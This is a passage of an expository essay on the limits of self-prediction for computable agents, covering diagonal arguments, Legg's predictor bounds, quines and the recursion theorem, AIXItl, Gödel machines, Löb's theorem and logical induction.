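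*Modeling running time* proves a similar theorem about a more practical question, whether a given program stops within a certain number of steps. No program can answer this for every program within about that same number of steps. If one could, a second program could run it on its own code and contradict the answer, by running forever if the answer was "it stops" and stopping at once otherwise.

The theorem compares how fast running times grow, so it implies little about an agent whose time bound is fixed at a million steps. A program can store the answers to any finite number of questions in a table. The formulas for the length and running time of *D* are more useful because they hold for fixed bounds.

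The sequence in the proof is also highly artificial. For most problems that people care about, the theorem doesn't settle whether there is a shortcut. The textbook chapter gives several examples, such as finding the longest path through a network, where the best known algorithms take exponential time but the theorem doesn't rule out a much faster one.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that a short program cannot be a very powerful predictor, even with unlimited time. In the paper, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of errors on it. The complexity of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

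Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. A program can print the predictor's contrary sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer, so this sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor. The predictor gets every bit of the sequence wrong and so doesn't learn it, which means the sequence's complexity is greater than *n*. The predictor's complexity must therefore be at least about *n*.

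Legg also shows that a predictor barely longer than this is enough. The predictor contains *h*, the number of programs of at most *n* bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next bit after *k* bits, it runs all programs of at most *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first *k* bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. For large enough *k*, only the *h* endless programs ever print *k* + 1 bits, so the predictor can stop waiting for the others once *h* programs have done so. With *n* = 1,000, writing down *h* takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

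The problem is finding *h*, because no general method can calculate it from *n*. If one existed, a short program could use it to calculate *h* and build the predictor, whose complexity would then be far too low for large *n*. Legg also proves that, for large enough *n*, a given formal system contains no proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If it did, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found one, then print that predictor. Apart from a fixed part, the program would need only the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. But the predictor's complexity must be at least about *n*, which is a contradiction for large *n*. Legg estimates that the limit is reached when *n* is around 1,000.

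A complexity of 1,000 bits is small by the standards of ordinary software, since it corresponds to 125 characters of text. A program of several megabytes easily meets Legg's length requirement, but to be a powerful predictor in his sense, it would also need the right information, which his result shows is extremely hard to obtain.

The difficulty comes entirely from sequences that take an enormous time to compute. If some program prints the first *n* bits in fewer than 2^*n* steps for all large enough *n*, a single short predictor learns the sequence, however long that program is. To predict the next bit after *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of at most *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps, then uses the prediction of the first program, in a fixed order, that agrees with the data. Eventually *n* is large enough that the right program is among those it runs. Each prediction takes about 4^(*n*+1)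 steps, which is about 4 trillion for *n* = 20 and 5 × 10^36 for *n* = 60.

So a short predictor can learn all these sequences if it has far more time than the programs that generate them. Legg considers limiting the predictor's time as well, and expects this to make the analysis much harder. His main result carries over to measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. If the measure combines length and running time, as Levin's Kt does, a powerful predictor must have high complexity, but this can come from either its length or its running time.

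Legg concludes that no elegant and general computable theory of prediction exists, and that the same holds for agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict those rewards. This conclusion depends on the meaning of "general", because his theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including ones that nobody could generate in the lifetime of the universe. A short predictor might still do well on nearly every sequence it is given in practice.

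### Predicting one's own decisions

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies the work of Hartmanis and Stearns to decisions. He models a decision-maker, or "decider", as a program that reads a problem and answers yes or no. If the program hasn't answered by a deadline *T*, that counts as a no.

Each decider that meets the deadline *T* has a number, and so does each problem. If a general method could predict any decider's answer to any problem within *T*, one could use it to build a new decider that answers problem *k* with the opposite of decider *k*'s answer. The new decider would also meet the deadline, so it would have a number, say 57. On problem 57 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method for predicting deciders must therefore sometimes take longer than *T*.

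Lloyd then considers deciders that can answer questions about themselves and other deciders. The same argument shows that such a decider cannot always work out its own decision in the time it takes to decide. He concludes that simulating your own decision-making is less efficient than simply deciding, and thinks this explains why people feel their choices are open until they have made them.

His "Turing test" consists of four questions that a decider asks itself:

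- Am I a decider?
- Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate?
- Can I simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that honestly answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model anything, but Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system comes close. He says anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

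This is too strong, because his proof shows only that a general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision. Lloyd also writes that predicting our decisions takes at least as much effort "on average" as making them, which the proof doesn't support either. One of his own examples suggests the opposite. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order long before he did, presumably without simulating his brain.

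Lloyd accepts that outsiders may predict a decision before the decider knows it. He imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works, which is possible because the computer can take more steps per second. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that speed is irrelevant to free will. In their example, a computer locked in a safe simulates a cook called John to find out what he will make for breakfast. Whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast should not affect whether John chose freely. They think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts to get the right answer.

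### Programs that remain predictable

Each of these proofs shows that a given method fails in at least one case, but not that such cases are common. They also don't identify any program that no method can predict. If *P* is wrong about *D*, one can add a line to *P* that gives the right answer for *D*. The improved predictor has a contrary program of its own, but it predicts *D* instantly.

Many slow programs are easy to predict. A program might calculate for a trillion steps, throw the result away and print 0. In one of Legg's examples, a sequence starts with a very long random string and continues with zeros forever. The sequence can be as complex as we like, yet a predictor that always answers 0 learns it. Krumm and Müller mention the orbits of gas planets, which Kepler's laws describe well without reference to individual molecules.

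The time a prediction takes also depends on the length of its output. A complete record of a computation of *t* steps has *t* entries, so writing it down takes about *t* steps, even for a very regular program. Predicting only the final answer may require as little as one bit of output. Most useful predictions are of the final answer and leave out nearly all the intermediate steps.

Stephen Wolfram calls processes that have no shortcut "computationally irreducible" and suspects that human decisions are among them. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal machine has to simulate most programs step by step, apart from some with obvious inefficiencies. They could not prove this, or even find a satisfactory exact statement of it. If the conjecture is true, predicting a typical program would be about as hard as running it, which is much more than the diagonal argument shows.

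The diagonal argument also requires the contrary program *D* to learn the prediction before it acts. *D* needs either the predictor's code and enough time to run it, or a way to ask for the prediction. A program that must answer within a million steps can't finish running a predictor that takes a billion, so it can't deliberately contradict the prediction unless someone tells it what the prediction is. Secret random choices by the predictor can also prevent the program from reproducing the prediction. Weather forecasting avoids this problem because the weather doesn't depend on the forecast, but an agent that predicts its own next action can learn the prediction before it acts and then do something else.

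## What a bounded agent can know of its own code

A program can contain a complete copy of its own text with little added length. AIXItl's text is also short, so it can easily fit within the length limit *l* that AIXItl sets for its candidate programs. But AIXItl takes up to 2^*l* times as many steps per cycle as it allows each candidate, so a candidate can contain AIXItl's code but can't run it in time.

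### How a program can contain its own text

Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. It can't simply quote its whole text, because the quotation would have to include itself. The solution is to write the main part down once and use it twice, as in this English version:

> Print the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

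Anyone who follows the first sentence writes out both sentences exactly as they stand.

Kleene's recursion theorem, which the diagonal argument relies on, extends this trick from printing to any computation. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) says that we can write a program "as if its full text is already given to us". *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) explains Kleene's proof in terms of programming languages. Let *p* be any program with two inputs, a text and some data *d*. We want a program *p\** that, given *d*, does whatever *p* would do given the text of *p\** and *d*.

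The proof uses a specialiser *s*, a routine that takes a program and a value and returns a new program with that value built in as its first input. There are two steps:

1. Write a program *r* that takes a text *q* and data *d*, computes *s*(*q*, *q*), and runs *p* on the result and *d*.
2. Let *p\** be *s*(*r*, *r*), which is *r* with its own text built in.

Running *p\** on *d* then gives

$$p^*(d) = r(r, d) = p(s(r, r), d) = p(p^*, d)$$

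If *p* prints its first input, *p\** is a quine. If *p* checks whether its two inputs are the same, *p\** recognises only its own exact text. It answers "no" to a copy with a single variable renamed, and no general method can tell whether two differently written programs always behave alike.

Making the copy takes little computation. Jones shows that it takes a fixed number of steps in a simple language with tree-shaped data. In a language that reads strings one symbol at a time, he measured between 20,000 and 40,000 steps for a small *p*.

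Running the copy can take much longer. In 1989, Jones and three colleagues used the theorem to write a program that computes the factorial 1 · 2 · … · *n*. To get the factorial of *n* - 1, the program ran its own text on a universal machine. That copy started another universal machine inside the first, and so on for *n* levels. The running time grew exponentially with *n*, although *n* multiplications would have been enough. They avoided the nesting by adding two instructions to the language. One supplied the text of the running program, and the other passed a program to the interpreter already running. The factorial then took time proportional to *n*, but every program in the language had to run on an interpreter.

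### A short text with a long running time

AIXItl's program consists of a fixed part and about log(*l* · *t* · *l_P*) bits for its three bounds. Suppose the fixed part has 10,000 bits, and the bounds are *l* = 20,000, *t* = 10^18 and *l_P* = 100,000. If we take unknown constants to be 1, the bounds add about 91 bits. The whole program then has about 10,100 bits, roughly half the length bound. But AIXItl takes up to 2^20,000 times *t* steps per cycle, and 2^20,000 has about 6,000 digits.

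The factor 2^*l* is an upper limit, because AIXItl runs only the programs that pass its proof check. But with generous bounds, many will pass. A policy that always claims 0 is easy to prove valid, and it has exponentially many variants that differ only in unused bits. Even two candidates that each use all their time would put AIXItl over *t*.

A designer can reduce the factor by lowering *l*, but if *l* is less than the length of AIXItl's own text, that text no longer qualifies as a candidate. In this example, *l* must be at least about 10,100, so the factor can still be as large as 2^10,100.

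Because candidates keep their working memory between cycles, one of them could simulate AIXItl a little at a time. But it would need up to 2^*l* cycles to reproduce one cycle of AIXItl, so it would fall further behind with each cycle.

Any computer that simulates itself completely must do so with some delay. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses the recursion theorem to prove that we might be living in a simulation that we are running. He assumes that a computer can calculate how the universe develops, and that the universe contains a universal computer whose memory can grow as needed. Some program on that computer can then calculate the exact state of the universe at a chosen moment, including the computer's own state. The endless nesting of simulations doesn't prevent this, because the program simulates only a limited stretch of time,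 and the simulation inside it is still unfinished when that stretch ends.

But Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes after the moment it simulates. If it finished by then, its memory at that moment would have to contain a full description of both itself and the outside world. This is impossible because the description would be longer than the memory's contents.

A delayed simulation therefore gives a computer information only about its own past. This would be of little use to AIXItl, because every candidate already receives a record of AIXItl's past actions but lacks its next action.

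### Similar length, different running time

AIXItl's next action is hard to work out because AIXItl takes so long to run, and a program's length is a very poor guide to its running time. The Busy Beaver problem illustrates this by asking how long a Turing machine with *n* states and two tape symbols can run on a blank tape before it halts.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. Some halt after one step. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, so 44 bits are enough to identify any of them.

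A six-state, two-symbol Turing machine can be specified in 56 bits. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* lists the record holders, starting with a machine from 1964 that runs for at least 436 steps. The contributor mxdys found the current one in June 2025. According to Blanchard and colleagues, it stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could run this machine to the end, so the bound comes from a mathematical analysis of its behavior.

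When AIXItl meets a program about as long as its own, it therefore matters on which side of each bound the program falls:

| Length | Steps per cycle | Example | What AIXItl can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most *l* | at most *t* | a much weaker copy of AIXItl | run it in every cycle, and follow it if a short enough proof shows that it is valid |
| at most *l* | more than *t* | AIXItl itself | run its first *t* steps, or use proofs about it |
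| more than *l* | at most *t* | a large neural network | run it only if its text appears in the observations |
| more than *l* | more than *t* | AIXItl with a large table added | use proofs about it |

The length bound is easier to get around. It limits a candidate's initial size, but not what it reads later. A candidate of a few hundred bits can read a program from its observations, store it in its working memory and run it. The stored program could have a billion bits, though reading it might take many cycles. The candidate still has to be valid after every possible history, including those in which the stored program is useless or misleading. It can use the program to choose actions, but it needs its own justification for the reward it claims.

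A longer program can sometimes be faster. Hutter gives the example of calculating the digits of π, which can be done with short, slow programs or long, fast ones. If a fast program fits within *l* and provably produces the same output as a slow one, a candidate can use it instead.

This could even work for AIXItl itself. If the same candidate had the highest claim in every cycle, AIXItl would act exactly as that candidate does, and the candidate fits within both bounds. But knowing this in advance would require knowing that no other candidate will ever make a higher claim, which AIXItl finds out by running them all.

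### Which weaker copies fit

A copy with smaller bounds may be fast enough to run. Let its length bound be *l'* and its time bound *t'*. Ignoring constant factors, it takes 2^*l'* · *t'* steps per cycle, so it fits within *t* only if

$$2^{l'} \cdot t' \le t, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad l' + \log_2 t' \le \log_2 t$$

Take an agent with *l* = 40 and *t* = 2^50. (In practice the fixed part of the program would be far longer than 40 bits, so these figures only illustrate the running time.) The agent can run the following copies:

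| Copy's length bound *l'* | Largest time bound *t'* | *t'* as a fraction of *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^40 | about a thousandth |
| 20 | 2^30 | about a millionth |
| 30 | 2^20 | about a billionth |
| 40 | 2^10 | about a trillionth |

Each of these copies takes 2^50 steps per cycle, while the agent takes 2^90. A copy that considers programs up to the same length as the agent does can give each only 1,024 steps.

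The copies can contain still weaker copies, but only for a few levels. A copy with *l'* = 20 and *t'* = 2^30 can run a second copy with bounds of 20 and 2^10, but the second has too little time to run a third with the same length bound. For a copy to have its own 10,100-bit text among its candidates, *t* must be at least 2^10,100.

These figures leave out the copy's set-up, in which it checks all proofs of up to *l_P'* bits. This takes about *l_P'*² · 2^(*l_P'*) steps, and the copy has to finish it before it can use its candidates' claims to choose its first action. With *t* = 2^50, the copy can check only proofs of up to 39 bits in one cycle, which is far too short for a useful proof. It could claim 0 in every cycle and continue the set-up in the background, but with proofs of up to 1,000 bits, it would need about 2^970 cycles to finish.

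Alternatively, the copy's text can store the results of the set-up. A table with one bit for every program of up to 20 bits takes about 2 million bits. If the copy needs only 1,000 of these programs, a list of them takes about 20,000 bits, and each cycle takes about 1,000 · *t'* steps. The copy is then faster but longer, and less general because it omits most of the candidates. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a measure for this kind of trade-off, the length of the shortest extra input that lets an agent reach a required performance with a given amount of work.

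Nobody has to calculate the list, because AIXItl considers every text within its length bound, including the one with the right list. But AIXItl runs this copy only if a proof of at most *l_P* bits shows that it is valid. A straightforward proof would include a validity proof for each of the 1,000 stored programs. If each takes 1,000 bits, *l_P* has to be about a million, and AIXItl's set-up takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

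An exact copy with smaller bounds may also fail to be valid. AIXItl reports the highest claimed value among its candidates, which can be too high if AIXItl later switches to a worse policy. A version that picks one candidate and keeps to it would avoid this problem, as long as that candidate never runs out of time.

Such a copy would add nothing as a policy. If its bounds are no larger than AIXItl's, AIXItl already runs all of its candidates and gives each at least as much time. The copy's claimed value can therefore never exceed the highest value claimed by those candidates. The copy is more useful as a rough model of another agent like AIXItl.

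### A copy as part of the environment

Another agent of this kind is part of the environment, where different limits apply. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange actions and percepts, and neither can read the other's working memory. The environment's program may contain any computation, including a copy of AIXItl with the same computational limits as the original. The model does not identify this copy as the agent itself.

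The value of a policy is a sum over all environment programs that fit the history, however slow they are. AIXItl is computable, unlike AIXI, which Meulemans and colleagues place outside its own class of environments. Environments that contain AIXItl therefore count towards the value of its policies, and they may have a fairly large weight because AIXItl's code is short.

A candidate can't run such an environment within its time limit, but it can still include it in its claim if it can prove a lower bound on the reward. Imagine that in the last cycle AIXItl chooses between A and B while a copy of equal strength goes left or right:

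| Action | Reward if the copy goes left | Reward if the copy goes right | Provable without predicting the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | at least 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | exactly 4 |

If this were the only environment that mattered, a candidate that can't predict the copy could claim 4 times the environment's weight for B but only 3 times for A, so AIXItl would choose B. A is better if the copy goes right, but a candidate can justify a higher claim for A only by proving what the copy will do.

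The candidate must also show that the environment fits the history. This is easy if the copy has had no effect on what AIXItl has observed. If the copy's earlier moves determined the observations, the candidate would have to prove what those moves were, which came from the same slow computation. It could instead use environments that store the earlier moves as plain data, but these programs are longer and so get less weight.

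People often say that an agent of this kind can only model programs that are faster than itself. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that Hutter considers bounds on environment models as well as on policies, and the statement is exact only for the agent with bounded models. Take a bounded mixture with *l* = 20 and *t* = 1 million that looks ten cycles ahead, with two possible actions and two possible percepts. It takes about 10^18 steps per cycle, while each of its models gets a million. A model that runs a copy of this agent step by step is therefore not in the mixture. (The mixture may still contain a fast model that gives the right answers. If the copy always goes left, "always left" is enough.)

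For AIXItl, the statement is correct about the policies it can run to the end, but not about the environments that determine their value.

### What larger bounds achieve

Raising *t* doesn't close the gap in running time between AIXItl and its candidates, because AIXItl's running time grows by the same factor. Raising *l* widens the gap. With *l* = 20, an agent with *t* = 10^12 has enough time to run the cycles of an agent with *t* = 10^6, but not its set-up.

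Larger bounds do help with programs whose length and running time stay fixed. Hutter argues that if a program of some length and running time outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl with sufficient bounds will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. Each AIXItl is also a fixed program, so a successor with large enough bounds can run it, but that successor can't simulate itself either.

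Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as *l*, *t* and *l_P* grow without limit. His earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, states this without the words "in some sense". Even in the limit, the agent does not fit within its own bounds. Every computable policy eventually fits as the bounds grow, but AIXI is not computable.

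An agent deciding whether to acquire more computing power would benefit from predicting how it would use that power. That depends on a version of itself with larger bounds, which is even slower than the current agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the environment keeps changing while the agent simulates what it would compute with greater resources. It suggests that the agent learn a model of itself, much as it learns a model of its environment, and use this self-model to evaluate possible improvements. This is not circular, because the agent has too little data and computing power to learn more than a rough model of itself.

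## Learning about slower programs without running them

An agent that does not have time to run a program may still learn something about it from a proof or from patterns in what similar programs do. A proof gives certainty, but the agent may never find one. Logical induction, a method from 2016, gives a probability at every stage, but nobody can say when that probability becomes reliable.

### Proof as a shortcut

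A program that adds up the first 10^30 odd numbers and prints the last digit of the total would take about 32,000 years to run on a computer that performs 10^18 additions a second. But the running totals are the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². The final total is therefore (10^30)², or 10^60, and the program prints 0.

This proof would be hardly any longer for 10^300 odd numbers. But suppose a program applies the hash function SHA-512 to its own output 10^30 times and prints the last bit. The only known way to prove what it prints is to write down all the intermediate results. Every program that halts has a proof of this kind, because each state of the machine follows from the one before, but the shortest proof may be about as long as the run itself.

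A proof can also establish a property of a program without determining its full output. Hutter's fastest algorithm uses proven limits on running time, and AIXItl relies on proofs that its candidate programs' reward estimates are never too high.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) applied proof to a program's own code. A Gödel machine is a computer that receives inputs and rewards over a single lifetime and can rewrite all of its software. It starts with two programs. One is a policy for acting in its environment, which can be any learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would increase the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life. The machine divides its time between the two, so unlike AIXItl it doesn't have to finish a proof search before it acts.

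The initial software contains axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- which inputs count as reward, and what instructions and actions cost
- what the designer knows about the environment, for example that it follows the speed prior
- ordinary mathematics, including probability
- the contents of the memory at the first step, including both programs
- the goal, usually the expected sum of future rewards

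These axioms let the machine prove things about its own future behaviour. The memory can hold a description of itself for the same reason a quine can print its own text.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs from axioms and rules of inference. They can also turn the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem, marked with the time. A proof can therefore use the result of a calculation the machine has just done. Schmidhuber includes this option because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. Reading the memory can change it, so the machine first checks that the part in question will stay the same while it reads.

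The searcher is looking for a theorem of the form

$$u(\text{rewrite at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{carry on at time } t_1)$$

where *u* is the expected reward from *t*₁ to the end of the machine's life. The time *t*₁ has to lie in the future, because the machine needs time to complete and check the proof. If *t*₁ has already passed, the proof is useless. Otherwise the machine waits until *t*₁ and runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

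Small rewrites are often the easiest to justify. The first rewrite might only change how the machine divides its time between acting and searching. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is better than going hungry. It can improve the route on the way.

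### In what sense a rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning it is worth more than continuing to search for a different one. Suppose rewrite A would raise the future reward from 10 to 20 but rule out rewrite B, which the searcher would find a minute later and which would raise the reward to 50. Continuing to search is then worth almost 50, which is more than A is worth. If the axioms are consistent and true, the machine can't prove that A is worth more, so it doesn't carry out A.

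The theorem's only stated assumption is that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can describe the hardware or environment incorrectly. For error-prone hardware, Schmidhuber suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability.

"Optimal" here also applies only to rewrites that the machine makes, and only in comparison with what its own searcher would have found. A machine that never finds a proof keeps its first policy, however bad it is.

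The comparison can be hard to prove because the value of carrying on depends on everything the current software would do from then on, including later rewrites. The machine can't simulate this in advance, but it may be able to prove an upper limit on that value. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the first policy is AIXItl, which earns nothing during its long set-up, although pressing a lever would bring the highest possible reward at every step. Suppose this reward is 1 and a billion steps remain. The machine proves that its current software will earn nothing for the next thousand steps, while a rewrite that presses the lever takes 100 steps to install. The rewrite then earns a billion minus 100, while carrying on earns at most a billion minus 1,000, whatever the searcher finds later.

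### What the machine cannot prove

The axioms include arithmetic, so by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, if they are consistent, some true statements have no proof. If one of these statements is that an improvement would raise the expected reward, the machine has to ignore that improvement. Schmidhuber answers that humans couldn't do much about such an improvement either. This seems to underrate testing, since programmers adopt most improvements without proof, because they work in trials. The machine can learn from trials too, but only if it can prove from its axioms that the results imply a higher expected reward.

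A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a second difficulty. Write □φ for "φ has a proof" and ⊢ for "the system proves". Then

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } \vdash \varphi$$

A system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. If it could prove this for every φ, it could prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. It can't even prove its own consistency, which the optimality theorem assumes.

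This matters for any rewrite that leaves a proof searcher running. Löb's theorem blocks the natural inference that later changes will be beneficial because later versions will make only changes they have proved beneficial. Schmidhuber writes that one proof covers all later rewrites at once, but he doesn't explain how a proof could avoid this obstacle. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner helps only if they lead to good rewrites, so even this example seems to depend on the blocked inference. The lever example doesn't, because its limit holds whatever the searcher finds.

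The difficulty also arises outside Gödel machines. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own statements.

Limiting the length of proofs helps only case by case. For one statement and one maximum length, a system can search all proofs up to that length and either find a proof of the statement or confirm that there is none. Either way, it can then prove that if the statement has a proof within that length, the statement is true, but the search takes exponential time. A bounded form of Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving this for all lengths at once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also uses this theorem to show that certain programs cooperate by proof.

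### How long the first proof may take

The searcher divides its time among proof techniques as Levin search does among programs. In a language with *K* instructions, a technique that has *L* instructions and needs *f* steps on its own therefore delivers its proof after about *K*^*L* · *f* steps. The following times assume 50 instructions, a technique that needs a million steps and a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second:

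| Length of the technique | Time until the search has the proof |
|---|---|
| 10 instructions | about 27 hours |
| 15 instructions | about a million years |
| 20 instructions | about 300 trillion years |

A short technique can produce a very long proof if the proof repeats similar steps. AIXItl, which checks every possible string, has no such advantage. Schmidhuber points out that Levin search and AIXItl keep their enormous constant factors forever, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher and remove them. But the original, slow searcher has to find the proof that justifies the first such rewrite. He leaves open which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

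### A market in mathematical statements

A proof search gives no indication of how likely a statement is until it succeeds. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If this digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

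Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each day, a program called a logical inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language. (A "day" is a round of computation, and later days can take longer.) A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day *n*, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

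Traders are programs that try to profit from mistakes in the prices. The number of steps a trader can take on day *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*. In that time, it writes down how many shares it will buy or sell at any given prices. These orders must be continuous, so a tiny change in the prices changes them only slightly.

A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 40, it can buy both for 70 cents, and one of them will be worth $1.

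Roughly speaking, a trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. The exact definition uses worlds, which are assignments of "true" or "false" to all statements that fit the theorems published so far. Let *T_i* be the trade on day *i*, including the money paid or received, and let *W* give the value of the trader's holdings in a world. The trader exploits the market if the set

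$$\{\, W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ fits the theorems published by day } n \,\}$$

is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader can be down before then is $4.50, on day 9. On day 10 each of its ten shares is worth $1, so it is $5 ahead. Its possible loss is limited and its profit keeps growing, reaching $50 by day 100, so it exploits the market.

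A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no trader of this kind exploits. Limiting the traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit would give a faster inductor that detects fewer patterns.

### How the algorithm brings in traders

The algorithm for setting prices uses a list of all polynomial-time traders. To make the list, one can pair every program with every polynomial and stop the program when it exceeds the number of steps the polynomial allows. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so there are *k* traders on day *k*.

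The algorithm gives copies of each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders if they could lose more than its budget. It then multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2^(-*k*-*b*) and adds them up to form one combined trader that can never lose more than $2.

Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose we raise the price of each statement it would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only statements that cost $1 and sells only statements that cost $0, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm tries different sets of fractions as prices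 until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(-*n*) dollars on day *n*.

The combined trader therefore gains less than $1 over all days. If any trader on the list exploited the market, the combined trader would too, since it places a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and loses at most $2 on the rest. So no trader on the list exploits the market.

### Predicting an output before the program finishes

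Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be statements that a program can write down in polynomial time, all of which have proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues show that

$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

where *P_n*(φ_*n*) is the price of the *n*th statement on day *n*. The proofs can be as long as we like.

For example, suppose a program takes 2^(2^*n*) steps on input *n* and always prints 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input *n* the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is short, and one can prove it for each *n* by running the program, which takes 2^1024 steps for input 10. Yet for every large enough *n*, the inductor gives the *n*th statement a probability of at least 99% by day *n*.

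Otherwise, a trader could make money by buying a share when the current statement costs less than 99 cents, waiting for the proof, collecting at least a cent of profit and starting again. It may have to wait a very long time for each proof, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, the profits would grow without limit.

The inductor also learns relations between statements. It may be unable to tell whether the program prints 0, 1 or 2, but its probabilities for the three outputs come to add up to 1. If none of the programs in a series ever halts, the inductor learns to assign a probability near 0 to their halting within any computable number of steps, even when the formal system can't prove that they run forever.

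### A distant digit of π

Known methods for finding a digit of π take at least about as many steps as the digit's position, so directly checking the statement "the 10^*n*th decimal digit of π is a 7" on day 40 would take some 10^40 steps. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, and no trader can pick out a group of them in which 7s are more or less common, the statement's price on day *n* converges to 10 cents.

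To see why, suppose the price keeps returning to 6 cents. A trader can buy a share each time, as long as the digits for all its earlier shares are known. A hundred shares cost $6, and about ten of them turn out to be worth $1 each, for a profit of about $4. The trader can lose some money in a run of bad luck, but over time the profits grow without limit. If the price kept returning to 20 cents, a trader could sell a hundred shares for $20 and later pay out only about $10. Either way, some trader would exploit the market, which can't happen with an inductor.

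Each statement's price moves from 10 cents to $0 or $1 when the deductive process eventually finds the digit. The price can also move earlier. If a quick method identified some of the digits as odd, and one in five of those were 7s with no further pattern, the prices of the statements about those digits would converge to 20 cents.

### Probabilities for its own probabilities

A version of the diagonal argument applies to logical inductors through the statement "on day *n*, the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is 30 cents, the statement is true, so a share is worth $1 and the price was too low. If the price is 70 cents, the statement is false, so the share is worth nothing and the price was too high.

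Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such statements converges to 50 cents, or to 80 cents if the statement mentions 80. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 30 cents and sells at 70 must do neither at some price in between. The inductor doesn't predict the statement correctly, but it isn't confidently wrong either. After day *n*, anyone with enough time can recalculate the exact price and find out whether the statement was true.

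The inductor also learns what its own prices are. If the price of φ_*n* on day *n* is clearly between 60 and 70 cents, then the price that day of the statement "the price of φ_*n* on day *n* is between 60 and 70 cents" approaches $1. If the price of φ_*n* is clearly outside this range, that statement's price approaches $0. Here "clearly" means by some margin, which can shrink towards zero as *n* grows.

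Prices also come to agree with what the inductor expects of its later prices. If *f*(*n*) is a later day and *E_n* stands for the inductor's expectation on day *n*, then

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big] \to 0$$

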